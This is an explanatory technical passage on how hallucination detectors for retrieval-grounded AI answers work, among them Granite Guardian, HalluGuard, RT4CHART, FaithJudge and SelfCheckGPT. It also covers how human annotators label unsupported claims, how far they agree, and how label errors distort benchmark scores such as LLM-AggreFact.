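To check the museum answer, an operator supplies the passage as a document, the answer as the assistant's message, and the groundedness criterion. IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B* defines this criterion as text that contradicts the documents, lacks support from them or extrapolates beyond them, so a "yes" means the answer is ungrounded. The model itself has to decide whether opening on Tuesdays is a fair inference from closing on Mondays or an unsupported extrapolation.

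Operators can also write their own criteria. For example, they can check for an omission, which a token tagger cannot mark, with the criterion "the response gives a price without the exceptions in the document." IBM trained version 4.1 to follow custom criteria more reliably than version 3.3, though Ollama advises testing such criteria before relying on them.

### From two words to a probability

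Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Guardian*, turn the model's probabilities for its one-word verdict into a graded score. Their method is for version 3.0, in which the first token of the output is the verdict. They take the 20 most probable tokens at that position and add up the probabilities of those that contain "yes", ignoring capitals and spaces. They do the same for "no". If the two sums are S(yes) and S(no), then

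P(risk) = S(yes) / (S(yes) + S(no))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.42, with the rest spread over other tokens. The two yes tokens sum to 0.55, so the risk is 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.42), or 0.57. If the calculation used only the two capitalised tokens, the risk would be 0.49, and the answer would pass at a cut-off of 0.5.

In version 4.1 the verdict follows any reasoning, so an operator who wanted this score would have to read the probabilities at that point. The model has usually written its conclusion by then, so the score probably reflects how firmly the model worded that conclusion more than how doubtful the case was.

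IBM's *What is Granite Guardian?* treats scores up to 0.3 as safe, sends those from 0.4 to 0.7 for review, and recommends flagging or restricting content that scores 0.8 or more. These bands make sense only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 70% of the answers scoring 0.7 are bad. An operator would need labelled answers from the system being monitored to check this.

### Training data and the three retrieval checks

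Each training example for Granite Guardian is a complete prompt, including the criterion, followed by the correct "yes" or "no". For the harm criteria, Padhi and colleagues had three hired annotators label each exchange. For hallucination, they relied mainly on synthetic data. They took questions, documents and short answers from the question-answering datasets HotPotQA and SQuAD 2.0, and had a language model write variations. For groundedness, they also used two collections of NLI pairs.

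One example uses a document about the American folk singer Peggy Seeger, who lived in Britain for more than 30 years. Her husband was born James Henry Miller, and the question is what nationality Miller's wife is.

| What the language model writes | Example | Check it helps to train |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | She is American | Serves as a good example |
| Wrong answer built from the document | She is British | Groundedness |
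| True statement that misses the question | She has lived in Britain for more than 30 years | Answer relevance |
| Question the document cannot answer | What is the name of Seeger's father? | Context relevance |

The wrong answers in this recipe all misuse material from the document. The recipe is not designed to produce errors that add information the document doesn't contain, like the ship models. Neutral pairs from the NLI collections could supply some of these.

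The three checks help an operator locate a fault. Suppose a visitor asks whether a four-year-old gets into the museum free. If the search component returns a passage about parking, the context relevance check should flag it, and the fault lies with the search. If the passage gives the prices but the generator replies that everyone pays 12 euros, the answer fails on groundedness. A grounded reply that the museum opened in 1974 would still fail on answer relevance. A correct reply that the passage doesn't give the price might also fail on answer relevance, because the criterion covers any text that does not adequately respond to the query. An operator who wants the generator to abstain when the passage lacks the answer would have to allow for this.

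### Reasoning before the verdict

A model's written reasoning can influence its verdict only if the model writes the reasoning first. Lynx, which Patronus AI released in 2024, was an early detector that worked in this order. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) describes it as an open model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Granite Guardian offers the same order as an option. In an example from IBM's documentation that uses version 3.3, the source describes a film that Jonas Mekas first showed on July 16, 1964, and also gives his date of birth, December 24, 1922. The answer gives the date of birth as the date of the first showing. Every part of that answer appears in the source, so a detector that looked mainly for matching words could easily pass it. Granite Guardian first generated reasoning that quoted the relevant sentences, identified the 1922 date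 as a birthday, and pointed out the faulty phrase. It then output the verdict "yes".

A reader can check such an explanation against the source in a few seconds, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its verdict. IBM Research warns that the reasoning "may not be faithful".

### How HalluGuard learns from a larger model

Bergeron and colleagues built HalluGuard to explain its classifications in writing and to be small enough for a company, such as a bank, to run on its own machines. It is based on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. HalluGuard receives a document and a claim, reasons about them, and then outputs a classification and a justification that cites the document. The researchers built its training data in five steps, without human labels.

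1. They sampled 250,000 English documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and kept 86,024 after removing unsafe, poor and repetitive ones.
2. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote each document in one of 18 styles, such as an interview or a formal report, so that the data would look less like web pages.
3. The same model wrote one claim per document. Half the claims had support, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter added information that the document did not contain.
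4. Two models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, each classified every claim and wrote out their reasoning and justification. The larger model's response became the "chosen" one and the smaller model's the "rejected" one.
5. They dropped pairs in which the larger model's verdict differed from the intended label. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral Large 2 then compared the two responses without knowing which was which, and a pair survived only if both preferred the chosen response. This left 75,360 pairs.

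Two human annotators compared the responses in 100 pairs. They agreed on 75 pairs and preferred the chosen response in 71 of those, so the assumption that the larger model writes better responses seems sound. The claims are a weaker point because the prompt for contradictions calls for claims that a reader could recognise as wrong "upon a quick read", whereas naturally occurring errors are often harder to spot. Dropping the cases that Qwen3-32B got wrong may also have removed some of the most instructive ones.

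Training a small model on a larger model's output is called distillation. The simplest way is imitation, in which the small model learns to give the chosen response a high probability. Imitation includes no penalty for the rejected response, which uses much of the same vocabulary and may become more probable as well. Odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne published in 2024, adds a penalty. Let P(y) be the average probability per token, as a geometric mean, that the model in training gives to a response y. Then

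odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ × log σ(log(odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)))

The first term is ordinary imitation. The second term shrinks as the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. In it, σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weight λ is 0.1 in HalluGuard.

Suppose P is 0.6 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one. The odds are 1.5 and 0.67, their ratio is 2.25, and the second term is 0.37 before weighting. If P for the rejected response falls to 0.2, the ratio rises to 6 and the second term falls to 0.15. The imitation term stays at 0.51, so only the second term rewards the model for making the rejected response less likely. Some other preference methods compare the model with a frozen copy of itself, which takes extra memory. ORPO doesn't need a copy, and Bergeron and colleagues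 trained HalluGuard in 16 hours on one graphics processor by adjusting small LoRA adapters.

Bergeron and colleagues tested the recipe by removing parts of it. With imitation alone, without ORPO, average balanced accuracy fell from 75.7% to 48.1%, worse than guessing. They count any output in the wrong format as an error, so formatting failures probably explain part of the fall. The test shows that ORPO produced a usable detector, but not how much it improved the detector's judgment.

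HalluGuard scored 8 points lower with its reasoning switched off, while Granite Guardian 4.1 lost less than half a point on the same collection of tests. IBM designed Granite Guardian to work with or without reasoning, but HalluGuard was trained only on responses that included it. HalluGuard's larger drop may therefore reflect its lack of training without reasoning as much as the value of reasoning itself.

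The justification is meant for a person who has to approve or reject the answer. For the ship models, the justification might be that the passage gives an opening year, prices and a closing day but no collection. GPT-4o rated HalluGuard's justifications about as highly as those of Qwen3-32B. But GPT-4o was acting as an LLM judge, so its ratings do not show whether people find the justifications useful.

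### Prompts and claim splitting

An LLM judge needs no training data. Its prompt usually contains the task, a definition of support, the source, the answer and the required output format. The prompt's wording can affect accuracy substantially. Tamber and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-72B two different prompts for judging whole summaries, and its average balanced accuracy over four datasets was 67% with one and 75% with the other.

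Many judges check one claim at a time. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, credit this approach to FActScore, a 2023 method for checking text against outside knowledge. In their system, a language model rewrites each sentence of the answer as claims that make sense on their own. The rewriting must keep negations, quantities, dates and words such as "may", because losing one can turn a supported claim into an unsupported one or hide an error. This model does not see the source. If it did, it might correct a mistake while rewriting, and the judge would approve a claim that the generator never made.

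False rejections add up when an answer is split into claims and one rejected claim fails the whole answer. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 18% of answers with ten supported claims.

The evidence that splitting improves verdicts on whole answers is mixed. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did worse on separate claims than on whole summaries, though the prompts also differed. Yu and colleagues compared their full system with a single prompt that asked GPT-4o mini to mark the errors directly. The full system had an F1 of 0.78 for whole answers, against 0.73 for the single prompt, and 0.40 against 0.08 for locating the errors in the text. Splitting seems to help most with finding which part of an answer is wrong.

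### Local and global checks in RT4CHART

RT4CHART reads the source both in pieces, to catch details, and whole, to connect facts that lie far apart. Yu and colleagues illustrate it with a four-sentence source about a subscription:

1. Only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
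4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The answer contains five claims. In the local check, the judge compares each claim with overlapping windows of the source. The windows are two sentences long in this example and 25 sentences long by default. For each window, the judge labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not found.

| Claim | Sentences 1–2 | Sentences 2–3 | Sentences 3–4 | Local label | Final label |
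|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Contradicted | Not found | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | Not found | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Supported |
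| The trial includes priority email support | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found | Not found |

A contradiction in any window decides the local label. If there is none, support in one window is enough. In SummaC, by contrast, the best-matching sentence determines the result regardless of the others. Because a single contradiction decides the label, every extra window adds another chance of a false contradiction. Precision was indeed lowest when Yu and colleagues used short windows with a large overlap, which produces the most windows.

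The global check then gives the judge the whole source. If the local label was "supported" or "contradicted", the judge also receives the window that produced that label, as a hint. If the label was "not found", the judge searches the source without a hint. In this example, it combines sentences 1, 2 and 4 and accepts the fourth claim. The system returns the final label, the sentence of the answer that contains the claim and, unless the label is "not found", the evidence from the source.

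Re-reading the whole source improved F1 on one of Yu and colleagues' two test sets and made no difference on the other. Even after both checks, the judge may miss a change in certainty, such as when "might happen" in the source becomes "will happen" in the answer. It also tends to flag good answers when the source repeats or contradicts itself.

### Labelled errors on the same article

Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which gives an LLM judge worked examples before it assesses a summary. The examples are other summaries of the same article, with the unsupported passages that human annotators marked, the related parts of the article and a label for each error. They come from FaithBench. For each of its 75 articles, annotators labelled ten summaries, each written by a different model. To test the method, Tamber and colleagues had the judge assess each summary with the other nine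 as examples.

The best balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 69% for the ordinary judges tested and 84% with FaithJudge, both using OpenAI's o3-mini. One plausible reason for the gain is that different generators may make errors on the same sentence of an article, so a labelled error in one output helps the judge find a similar error in another. Another is that the labels show how strict the annotators were, which a short definition cannot fully convey.

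The method depends on people having already labelled errors on that article. It therefore suits a leaderboard, where each new generator summarises the same articles, but not a live service, where the source may be a document nobody has annotated.

### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) was designed for cases with no source to check against. It samples several answers to the same question from the generator and compares them, on the assumption that facts the model has learned will recur while invented details will vary.

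Yu and colleagues adapted the method to grounded generation. They generated ten more answers to the same question, using the same source, and asked a judge whether each one supported the original answer. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5. The average is the inconsistency score, and a score above 0.5 marks the answer as a hallucination. If eight of the ten new answers also mention ship models and two do not, the score is 0.2, so the method does not mark the ship models as a hallucination.

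When a source exists, checking whether answers agree with each other is a weak substitute for checking them against the source. A generator may misread an ambiguous sentence the same way every time, or repeatedly draw on the same strong but irrelevant memory. A correct detail can also look doubtful because the other answers left it out. The adapted SelfCheckGPT found only 14% and 17% of the bad answers in Yu and colleagues' two test sets, although most of the answers it flagged were bad. SelfCheckGPT was originally designed to work without a source, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it works on open questions. They do suggest that many errors in grounded generation recur when the generator answers again.

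### Shared blind spots

The same problem could affect any LLM judge. Generators and judges learn from much the same text, and an operator may use one model for both jobs. A judge may then accept a claim for the same reason that the generator wrote it. If both models have learned that maritime museums usually hold ship models, the judge may accept that detail even if the source doesn't mention it. In a real example from Yu and colleagues, the source named a plaintiff as "Joe Doe", but the generator wrote "John Doe", the usual placeholder name, probably from memory.

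Distillation can pass on such weaknesses. HalluGuard learned its reasoning from Qwen3-32B. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the claims in its training data and was also one of the two models that filtered the responses. The training data is therefore unlikely to contain correctly labelled examples of errors that both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B tend to miss.

One reply is that checking a claim is easier than writing an answer. The judge's prompt contains the evidence and a narrow question, so gaps in the judge's memory should matter less. The "John Doe" case offers some support. Yu and colleagues found it while correcting the labels of an existing dataset, and they reviewed only answers on which a language model had disagreed with the original human labels. The model therefore flagged an answer in which the human annotators had missed this error, though possibly because of something else in the answer.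 However, memorised information can presumably still override the evidence in a judge's prompt, as Ma, Zhang and Nie found for generators.

Another reply is to use judges from different developers. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard combines verdicts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Tamber and colleagues' results allow a rough test of how much this helps. With FaithJudge's prompt, Qwen-2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o had balanced accuracies of 73%, 78% and 80%. If their mistakes were independent, and each judge was equally accurate on good and bad summaries, a majority vote would reach about 86%. The actual vote reached 81%, which was lower than o3-mini's score alone. Some of the shortfall may come from judges being more accurate on one kind of summary than the other, and some from summaries that are hard for any reader. Still, judges from three developers seem to make many of the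 same mistakes.

Human labels are a more direct remedy because they add information that does not come from another model. FaithJudge's gain shows that giving a judge these labels removes some of its errors. Operators can also find shared errors by checking a judge against human labels on their own generator's answers.

IBM Research's *Building AI more like software* describes small adapters that let a Granite 4.1 model check for hallucinations without a separate guardian model. The generator and detector then share nearly all their weights, so the detector may miss the generator's mistakes. Training the adapter on examples of errors may offset this, but an operator would want to test it on mistakes that the same Granite model had made.

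### Cost and openness to inspection

The main advantage of IBM's adapters is speed. Switching a model to a new task usually means processing the whole conversation again, but one type of adapter can reuse the earlier computation. The other designs need at least one more pass through a language model, and some need many.

| System | Work for one answer | Access to the model | What a reviewer sees |
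|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 4.1 | One call to an 8B model per criterion | Open weights | Yes or no, with optional reasoning |
| Lynx | A call to an 8B or 70B model | Open weights | Reasoning and a verdict |
| HalluGuard | One call to a 4B model per claim | Open release planned | Verdict and justification |
| FaithJudge | One call with a long prompt | Depends on the judge | Verdict |
| RT4CHART | Several calls per claim | Depends on the judge | Label and any evidence for each claim |
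| SelfCheckGPT, adapted | Ten new answers and ten comparisons | Depends on the generator and judge | One score |

RT4CHART's default settings produce three windows for a 55-sentence source, so checking an answer with five claims takes 15 local judgments and five global ones. Yu and colleagues paid about one cent per answer with GPT-4o mini. At that price, auditing a few thousand answers after an update is cheap, but checking a million costs about $10,000. IBM recommends its guardian model, which has only 8 billion parameters, for monitoring and spot checks where moderate cost and delay are acceptable. For tighter limits on cost and delay, it suggests a smaller Granite model, but that model detects hate and profanity, not hallucination.

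Open weights let an operator keep one version of a detector indefinitely, read its token probabilities and run it without sending documents to another company. A commercial judge offers less control. Yu and colleagues got slightly different results from GPT-4o mini in three identical runs, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Replacing the judge changed the results more. With GLM-4.7, an open model, as the judge, RT4CHART caught more of the bad answers in both test sets but also raised more false alarms, so an operator who changes the judge would need to measure its errors again.

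## How people label hallucinations and how far they agree

To measure a detector's errors, developers need answers that human annotators have already checked against their sources for unsupported claims. The developers then count how often the detector's verdicts match the annotators'. But annotators miss errors and disagree about what counts as one, so a detector's score depends partly on how the annotators worked.

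### What annotators look for

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the source of LettuceDetect's training labels, is one of the largest collections of human-labelled hallucinations. It contains 17,790 responses from six models, including GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 2, to 2,965 inputs. The inputs are split roughly equally among three tasks: answering an everyday question from three retrieved passages, summarising a news article, and describing a restaurant or bar from its Yelp record and a few customer reviews. The annotators, supplied by a vendor and paid $25 an hour, had degrees in English, communications or similar fields. Each annotator saw the source and all six responses on one page, marked every hallucinated span and classified each as one of four types.

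| | Evident | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the source | Wrong numbers, misspelled names, direct contradictions | A substituted term that changes the meaning or severity |
| Baseless information | Invented details | Inferred details, opinions or common assumptions |

In one example of an evident conflict, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response says "the best pictures" come between weeks 20 and 32. Every number in the response appears in the source, so an annotator who only checked for matching numbers would miss the error.

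Niu and colleagues added tags for two contentious kinds of span. One tag marks unsupported details that may be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The other marks spans where a model treated an empty field in the Yelp record as "no". Both kinds count as hallucinations by default, but users of the dataset can exclude them.

FaithBench sorts hallucinations by how much a reader would mind them. An "unwanted" hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that a reader could neither infer from it nor confirm from general knowledge, such as "the pizza is yummy" when the passage only says that someone ordered a pizza. If the passage mentions the price of "Tesla's Model S", adding that Tesla makes the car is "benign". Rounding a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes to "almost 3 hours" is "questionable".

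TRIVIA+, a dataset by Chen and colleagues, contains 3,224 answers by three models to questions about supplied texts. The texts average 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000. Annotators gave each sentence one of the four labels introduced earlier: supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Written guidelines cover many hard cases. A paraphrase or a number that follows by arithmetic counts as supported. A person's job title doesn't count as supported if the source omits it, even if the annotator can find it online. When two labels fit equally well, "contradicted" takes priority over the others and "not mentioned" takes priority over "supported".

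### The museum on Tuesdays

If the source says only that the museum is closed on Mondays, these rules lead to different labels for the claim that it is open on Tuesdays.

| Dataset | How an annotator might reason | Label | Counts as a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Museums usually open on the days they don't list as closed, but that is a common assumption | Subtle baseless information | Yes |
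| FaithBench | The passage doesn't say so, but common sense supports it | Benign | No |
| FaithBench | People would disagree about whether this is a hallucination | Questionable | Yes |
| TRIVIA+ | The claim follows from the text by reasoning | Supported | No |
| TRIVIA+ | "Supported" and "not mentioned" fit equally well | Not mentioned | Yes |

The last column for FaithBench follows Bao and colleagues, who count questionable summaries as hallucinated and benign ones as faithful when they test detectors. Two annotators can carefully follow the same FaithBench or TRIVIA+ instructions and still reach opposite verdicts. For example, one may accept the inference from a single closing day, while the other may reject it because they know of small museums that close for half the week and print only part of their timetable.

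If 70% of careful readers accept the inference, two annotators chosen at random will agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though neither has misread anything. A more specific rule would remove this disagreement, but better training or closer attention would not. The rule could state, for example, that a list of closing days is complete unless the source suggests otherwise, though no set of guidelines can cover every such case.

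Counting different labels can also change how generators rank. On FaithBench's deliberately difficult passages, 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain an unwanted hallucination, which ties it for third of ten models. Also counting questionable and benign hallucinations raises its rate to 83% and moves it down to seventh.

### How often annotators agree

Two annotators labelled each RAGTruth response independently. They agreed on 91.8% of whole responses and 78.8% of spans. Spans are harder to agree on because annotators must decide where an error begins and ends as well as whether there is one. In the museum answer, one annotator might mark "for everyone" and another "12 euros for everyone". Both would have found the same error, but their marks would share only 12 of 21 characters.

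Some agreement would occur by chance, so researchers often report a corrected figure:

corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Agreement corrected for chance is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In RAGTruth, 43.1% of responses contain a marked span. Two people who each flagged that share at random would agree on 0.431² + 0.569² of responses, or 51%. If both annotators flagged responses at the overall rate, their 91.8% agreement on whole responses gives a corrected figure of about (0.918 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.83.

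Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and allows for different numbers of annotators per item. Most of their 11 annotators specialised in hallucination detection, and half had published on hallucination at leading conferences. Two labelled every summary, and a third labelled most. Bao and colleagues kept only the most serious label each annotator gave within a summary, treating questionable as worse than benign. Agreement depended heavily on which labels they included.

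| Labels compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Consistent, unwanted | 0.749 |
| Consistent, benign, unwanted | 0.679 |
| Consistent or benign, questionable, unwanted | 0.582 |

The "questionable" label is for cases on which people differ, so the low alpha in the last row is unsurprising and does not necessarily mean that the annotators were careless.

These specialists still appear to agree less than RAGTruth's annotators did, partly because their task was harder. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which five existing detectors disagreed, which left out most of the obvious cases. But FaithBench's published alphas appear to describe agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements, whereas RAGTruth's percentages describe independent labels. When FaithBench's annotators first worked alone, alpha could be as low as 0. Discussion raised agreement substantially, although annotators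 could keep a label if they were confident in it.

For TRIVIA+ items with three independent votes, Chen and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed on a label, it was right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that the long sources made the work difficult. To label a claim "not mentioned", an annotator has to be sure that the support appears nowhere in the text, which takes far more reading in a document of 94,000 characters than in a short one.

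### Turning several opinions into one label

RAGTruth sent a response to a third reviewer if the first two annotators differed considerably. For the first third of TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues used a longer procedure:

1. Two annotators label each sentence.
2. If they disagree, two more annotators label it.
3. If fewer than three of the four labels match, two more annotators vote, for a maximum of six votes.

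For the rest of the data, three annotators labelled each sample, and the majority decided the label of each sentence. Before this stage, Chen and colleagues used the Dawid-Skene model to remove several weak annotators. This statistical method estimates each person's error rates by comparing their labels with everyone else's, so it needs no answer key. However, it may rate a careful annotator as unreliable if they regularly find errors that the others miss.

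Voting works best when annotators make different mistakes. If each of three annotators is right 77% of the time, their mistakes are independent and there are only two possible labels, the majority will be right about 87% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a label that two annotators agree on should be right about 92% of the time (0.77² / (0.77² + 0.23²)). Chen and colleagues measured 89%. With four labels to choose from, independent mistakes would coincide even less often than this calculation assumes, so the shortfall suggests that annotators tend to make some of the same mistakes.

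Extra votes cannot correct a shared mistake if they are collected only after a disagreement. If two annotators both overlook the ship models in the museum answer, their labels match and no third person checks the sentence. Similarly, FaithBench's discussions help when one annotator has found an error and can show it to the others, but not when everyone has missed it.

A dataset also needs a rule for combining sentence labels into a label for the whole answer. TRIVIA+ uses the strictest sentence label, so one unfaithful sentence makes the whole answer unfaithful. In its example, an answer gives the correct date and place of the Battle of Gettysburg but counts as unfaithful because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number missing from the source. Under this rule, 1,123 of the 3,224 answers (35%) are unfaithful. The rule suits readers who need every sentence to be reliable, but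 a longer answer gives annotators more chances to reject a faithful sentence by mistake, as it does for an LLM judge.

### Pooling datasets with different rules

LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark assembled by MiniCheck's developers, now combines eleven existing human-labelled datasets, including RAGTruth. They cover summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings; Wikipedia sentences paired with the pages they cite; sentences from AI search engines; and answers to experts' questions. This variety makes a detector that has learned only one kind of text less likely to score well. *HalluMix* (2025), another mixed benchmark with a similar aim, criticises earlier tests as often synthetic and too narrowly focused on one form of question answering.

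To combine the datasets, the developers converted each item into a document, a claim and a label of either supported or unsupported. Anything short of full support counts as unsupported, including sentences originally labeled as partially supported in WiCE, the dataset of Wikipedia sentences. The converted labels therefore don't distinguish a claim that is partly right, such as "the museum costs 12 euros for everyone", from one with no support at all, such as "the museum holds ship models".

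Annotators can apply different standards even when their labels have the same names. RAGTruth's annotators marked added information as a hallucination even when it was true, while another team may have been more lenient about background knowledge or easy inferences. The claim about Tuesdays could therefore be labelled unsupported in one part of the benchmark while a very similar claim is labelled supported in another. A detector with a single cut-off cannot match both standards, so its average score over the eleven datasets partly depends on how closely its strictness matches the annotators'. Separate scores for each dataset are more informative because they show where a detector and a group of annotators differ.

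### What relabelling RAGTruth found

Two later projects re-examined parts of RAGTruth and found many more hallucinations. One produced RAGTruth++, which covers 408 responses from the question-answering and summarisation tasks and is available as Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*. Yu and colleagues report that two annotators reviewed the responses independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. They don't mention any machine assistance.

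Blue Guardrails has a hallucination detector to sell, so it benefits from evidence that hallucinations are common and easily missed. Its *Hallucination Detection Comparison* tests that detector alongside six others. This commercial interest is a reason for others to check a sample of the new labels, though it does not make them wrong. A tenfold increase in spans could also come partly from a stricter standard, or from marking several short spans where the original annotators marked one long one.

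Yu and colleagues made the larger set, RAGTruth-Enhance, which has 2,675 responses and covers all three tasks in RAGTruth's test set. A language model first judged every response, and its verdict differed from the original annotation for 1,546 of them (58%). Two of the researchers then reviewed each of these responses independently and resolved their differences by discussion. The team kept the original labels for the other 1,129.

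The new labels contain 1.68 times as many hallucinated responses and 3.1 times as many hallucinated spans as the original labels. The reviewers found at least one error in 676 responses where the original annotators had marked none. Yu and colleagues sorted the 3,540 added spans by their likely cause.

| Kind of error | Share of added spans |
|---|---|
| Unsupported generalisation | 38.6% |
| Wrong number or faulty logic | 25.4% |
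| Inference stated as fact | 17.5% |
| Interference from the model's memory | 8.1% |
| Other | 10.3% |

Some of the added spans are errors that the first annotators plainly overlooked. In one case, the source said that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response said "100 passengers and 5 crew". Almost any reader would accept that as an error. Generalisations and inferences, which make up over half of the added spans, leave more room for judgement. The increase therefore probably includes both errors that the first annotators missed and claims that they would have defended.

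The model's help could have biased the result, because the reviewers looked only where the model disagreed with the original label. An error that both the model and the original annotators missed would usually stay unmarked. Yu and colleagues checked 70 unflagged responses and found the labels more than 98% accurate, which means at most one mistake in the sample. But 70 responses are too few to rule out an error rate of 5%, which would mean about 56 wrong labels among the 1,129.

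The reviewers may also have deferred to the model. They knew that the model had flagged the existing label as wrong in every case they reviewed, and knowing this can make a doubtful claim look worse. Yu and colleagues give 1,546 as both the number of responses the model flagged and the number whose labels finally changed. If both figures are exact, the reviewers never upheld an original annotation. That would be surprising for a task on which specialists often differ, though Yu and colleagues may be using the number loosely.

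Another problem is that the reviewers also built RT4CHART, the LLM-based detector they later tested with these labels. If their standard shifted towards what a language model would flag as unsupported, the labels would favour detectors based on language models. A better design would mix flagged and unflagged responses, hide the flags, and use reviewers with no detector in the test. The difference in how often they found errors in each group would show how much the model's flags had really identified.

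Even with these doubts, the clear factual errors among the new spans show that the original labels were incomplete. This is compatible with the 91.8% agreement that Niu and colleagues reported, because two annotators who both miss a small mistake still count as agreeing.

### How label errors limit a measured score

Even a perfect detector would lose points wherever the labels were wrong. RAGTruth allows a rough estimate of the size of this loss. Suppose the RAGTruth-Enhance labels are correct and include every response that the original annotators marked as containing hallucinations. A perfect detector would then flag 168 responses for every 100 that the original annotators marked. Scored against the original labels, it would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.60 (100 / 168), and an F1 of 0.75.

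A detector that follows the corrected labels can reach an F1 of at most 0.75 on the original ones, but a less accurate detector can score higher if it learns the annotators' habits. Niu and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model on RAGTruth's labels, and it reached an F1 of 0.79 on the original test set. It may have done so partly by learning which kinds of error the annotators usually left unmarked. A higher score on the original labels therefore would not prove that a detector finds more real errors.

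Random labelling errors also do more damage when bad answers are rare. In the earlier example, 100 of the 1,000 answers were bad. If annotators mislabel 5% of each group, they record 5 bad answers as good and 45 good answers as bad.

| | Labelled bad | Labelled good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly bad | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Truly good | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

A perfect detector flags exactly the 100 bad answers. Measured against these labels, its accuracy and precision are both 0.95, but its recall is only 95 / 140, or 0.68. Its F1 is 0.79 and its balanced accuracy is 0.84. Recall is low because nearly a third of the answers labelled bad are actually good. Even a small rate of false rejections by annotators can therefore give an excellent detector mediocre scores.

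Label errors also hide differences between detectors. Let a be a detector's true accuracy and q the accuracy of the labels. If there are two possible verdicts and the detector's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' mistakes, then

measured accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If labels are 89% accurate, a detector with a true accuracy of 95% would score 85.1% against them, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 81.2%. The 5-point gap shrinks to 3.9 points, which is harder to distinguish from chance in a small test. These figures assume that the detector's mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. If the detector shares the annotators' mistakes, its measured score will be higher. Chen and colleagues saw scores inflated in this way when they tested LLM-based detectors against labels from another language model.

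In TRIVIA+, a single annotator was right about 77% of the time, but the final labels combine several people's votes and should be more accurate. A detector measured against those labels could therefore score higher than a typical annotator.

### What more votes and reviews can repair

Having more people label each text and vote helps most with careless mistakes, such as a misread date or a skipped line, because different people tend to make them in different places. Voting is less useful for errors that most people overlook. A detector can help find those by flagging suspicious sentences for human review, even if many of its flags are wrong, as long as the reviewers also check a good sample of the sentences it didn't flag.

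Neither majority voting nor adjudication settles whether the museum is open on Tuesdays. If 70% of readers accept the inference, adding voters makes a final label of "supported" more likely, but the other 30% have not made a mistake. An adjudicator can make the dataset consistent by imposing a rule, but that rule may not suit every user. A museum might accept the inference, while a hospital checking a clinic's opening hours might not.

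Datasets can record this disagreement in their labels. FaithBench labels questionable claims separately, and RAGTruth tags additions that may be true, so developers can include or exclude these cases. They can then score a detector separately on the claims that nearly everyone judges alike and on the disputed ones. Errors on the agreed claims are real failures, while errors on the disputed ones may only show that the detector is stricter or more lenient than the people who labelled the data.

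## Detectors tested against human labels

The best detectors reach a balanced accuracy of about 80% on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that pools eleven human-labelled datasets. Their scores on the individual datasets range from 59% to 92%. Two detectors with nearly equal scores can miss very different numbers of unsupported claims.

### The LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

The test set has 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. The leaderboard computes balanced accuracy on each dataset and averages the results, so the 358 claims in WiCE count as much as the 16,371 from RAGTruth.

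In 2026 several companies released decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that these models held the top five places in November 2026, with nimble-v4-max from Bespoke Labs in first. The paper's own system, also called GauntletScore, matched nimble-v4-max. It puts questions about each claim to as many as three models from different providers and accepts a contradiction only if two of them agree.

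| System | Parameters | RAGTruth part (%) | Average of 11 datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | Several models | 87.8 | 79.5 |
| nimble-v4-max | 27B | 90.5 | 79.5 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not stated | 87.0 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 7B | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| HalluGuard | 4B | 84.4 | 77.1 |
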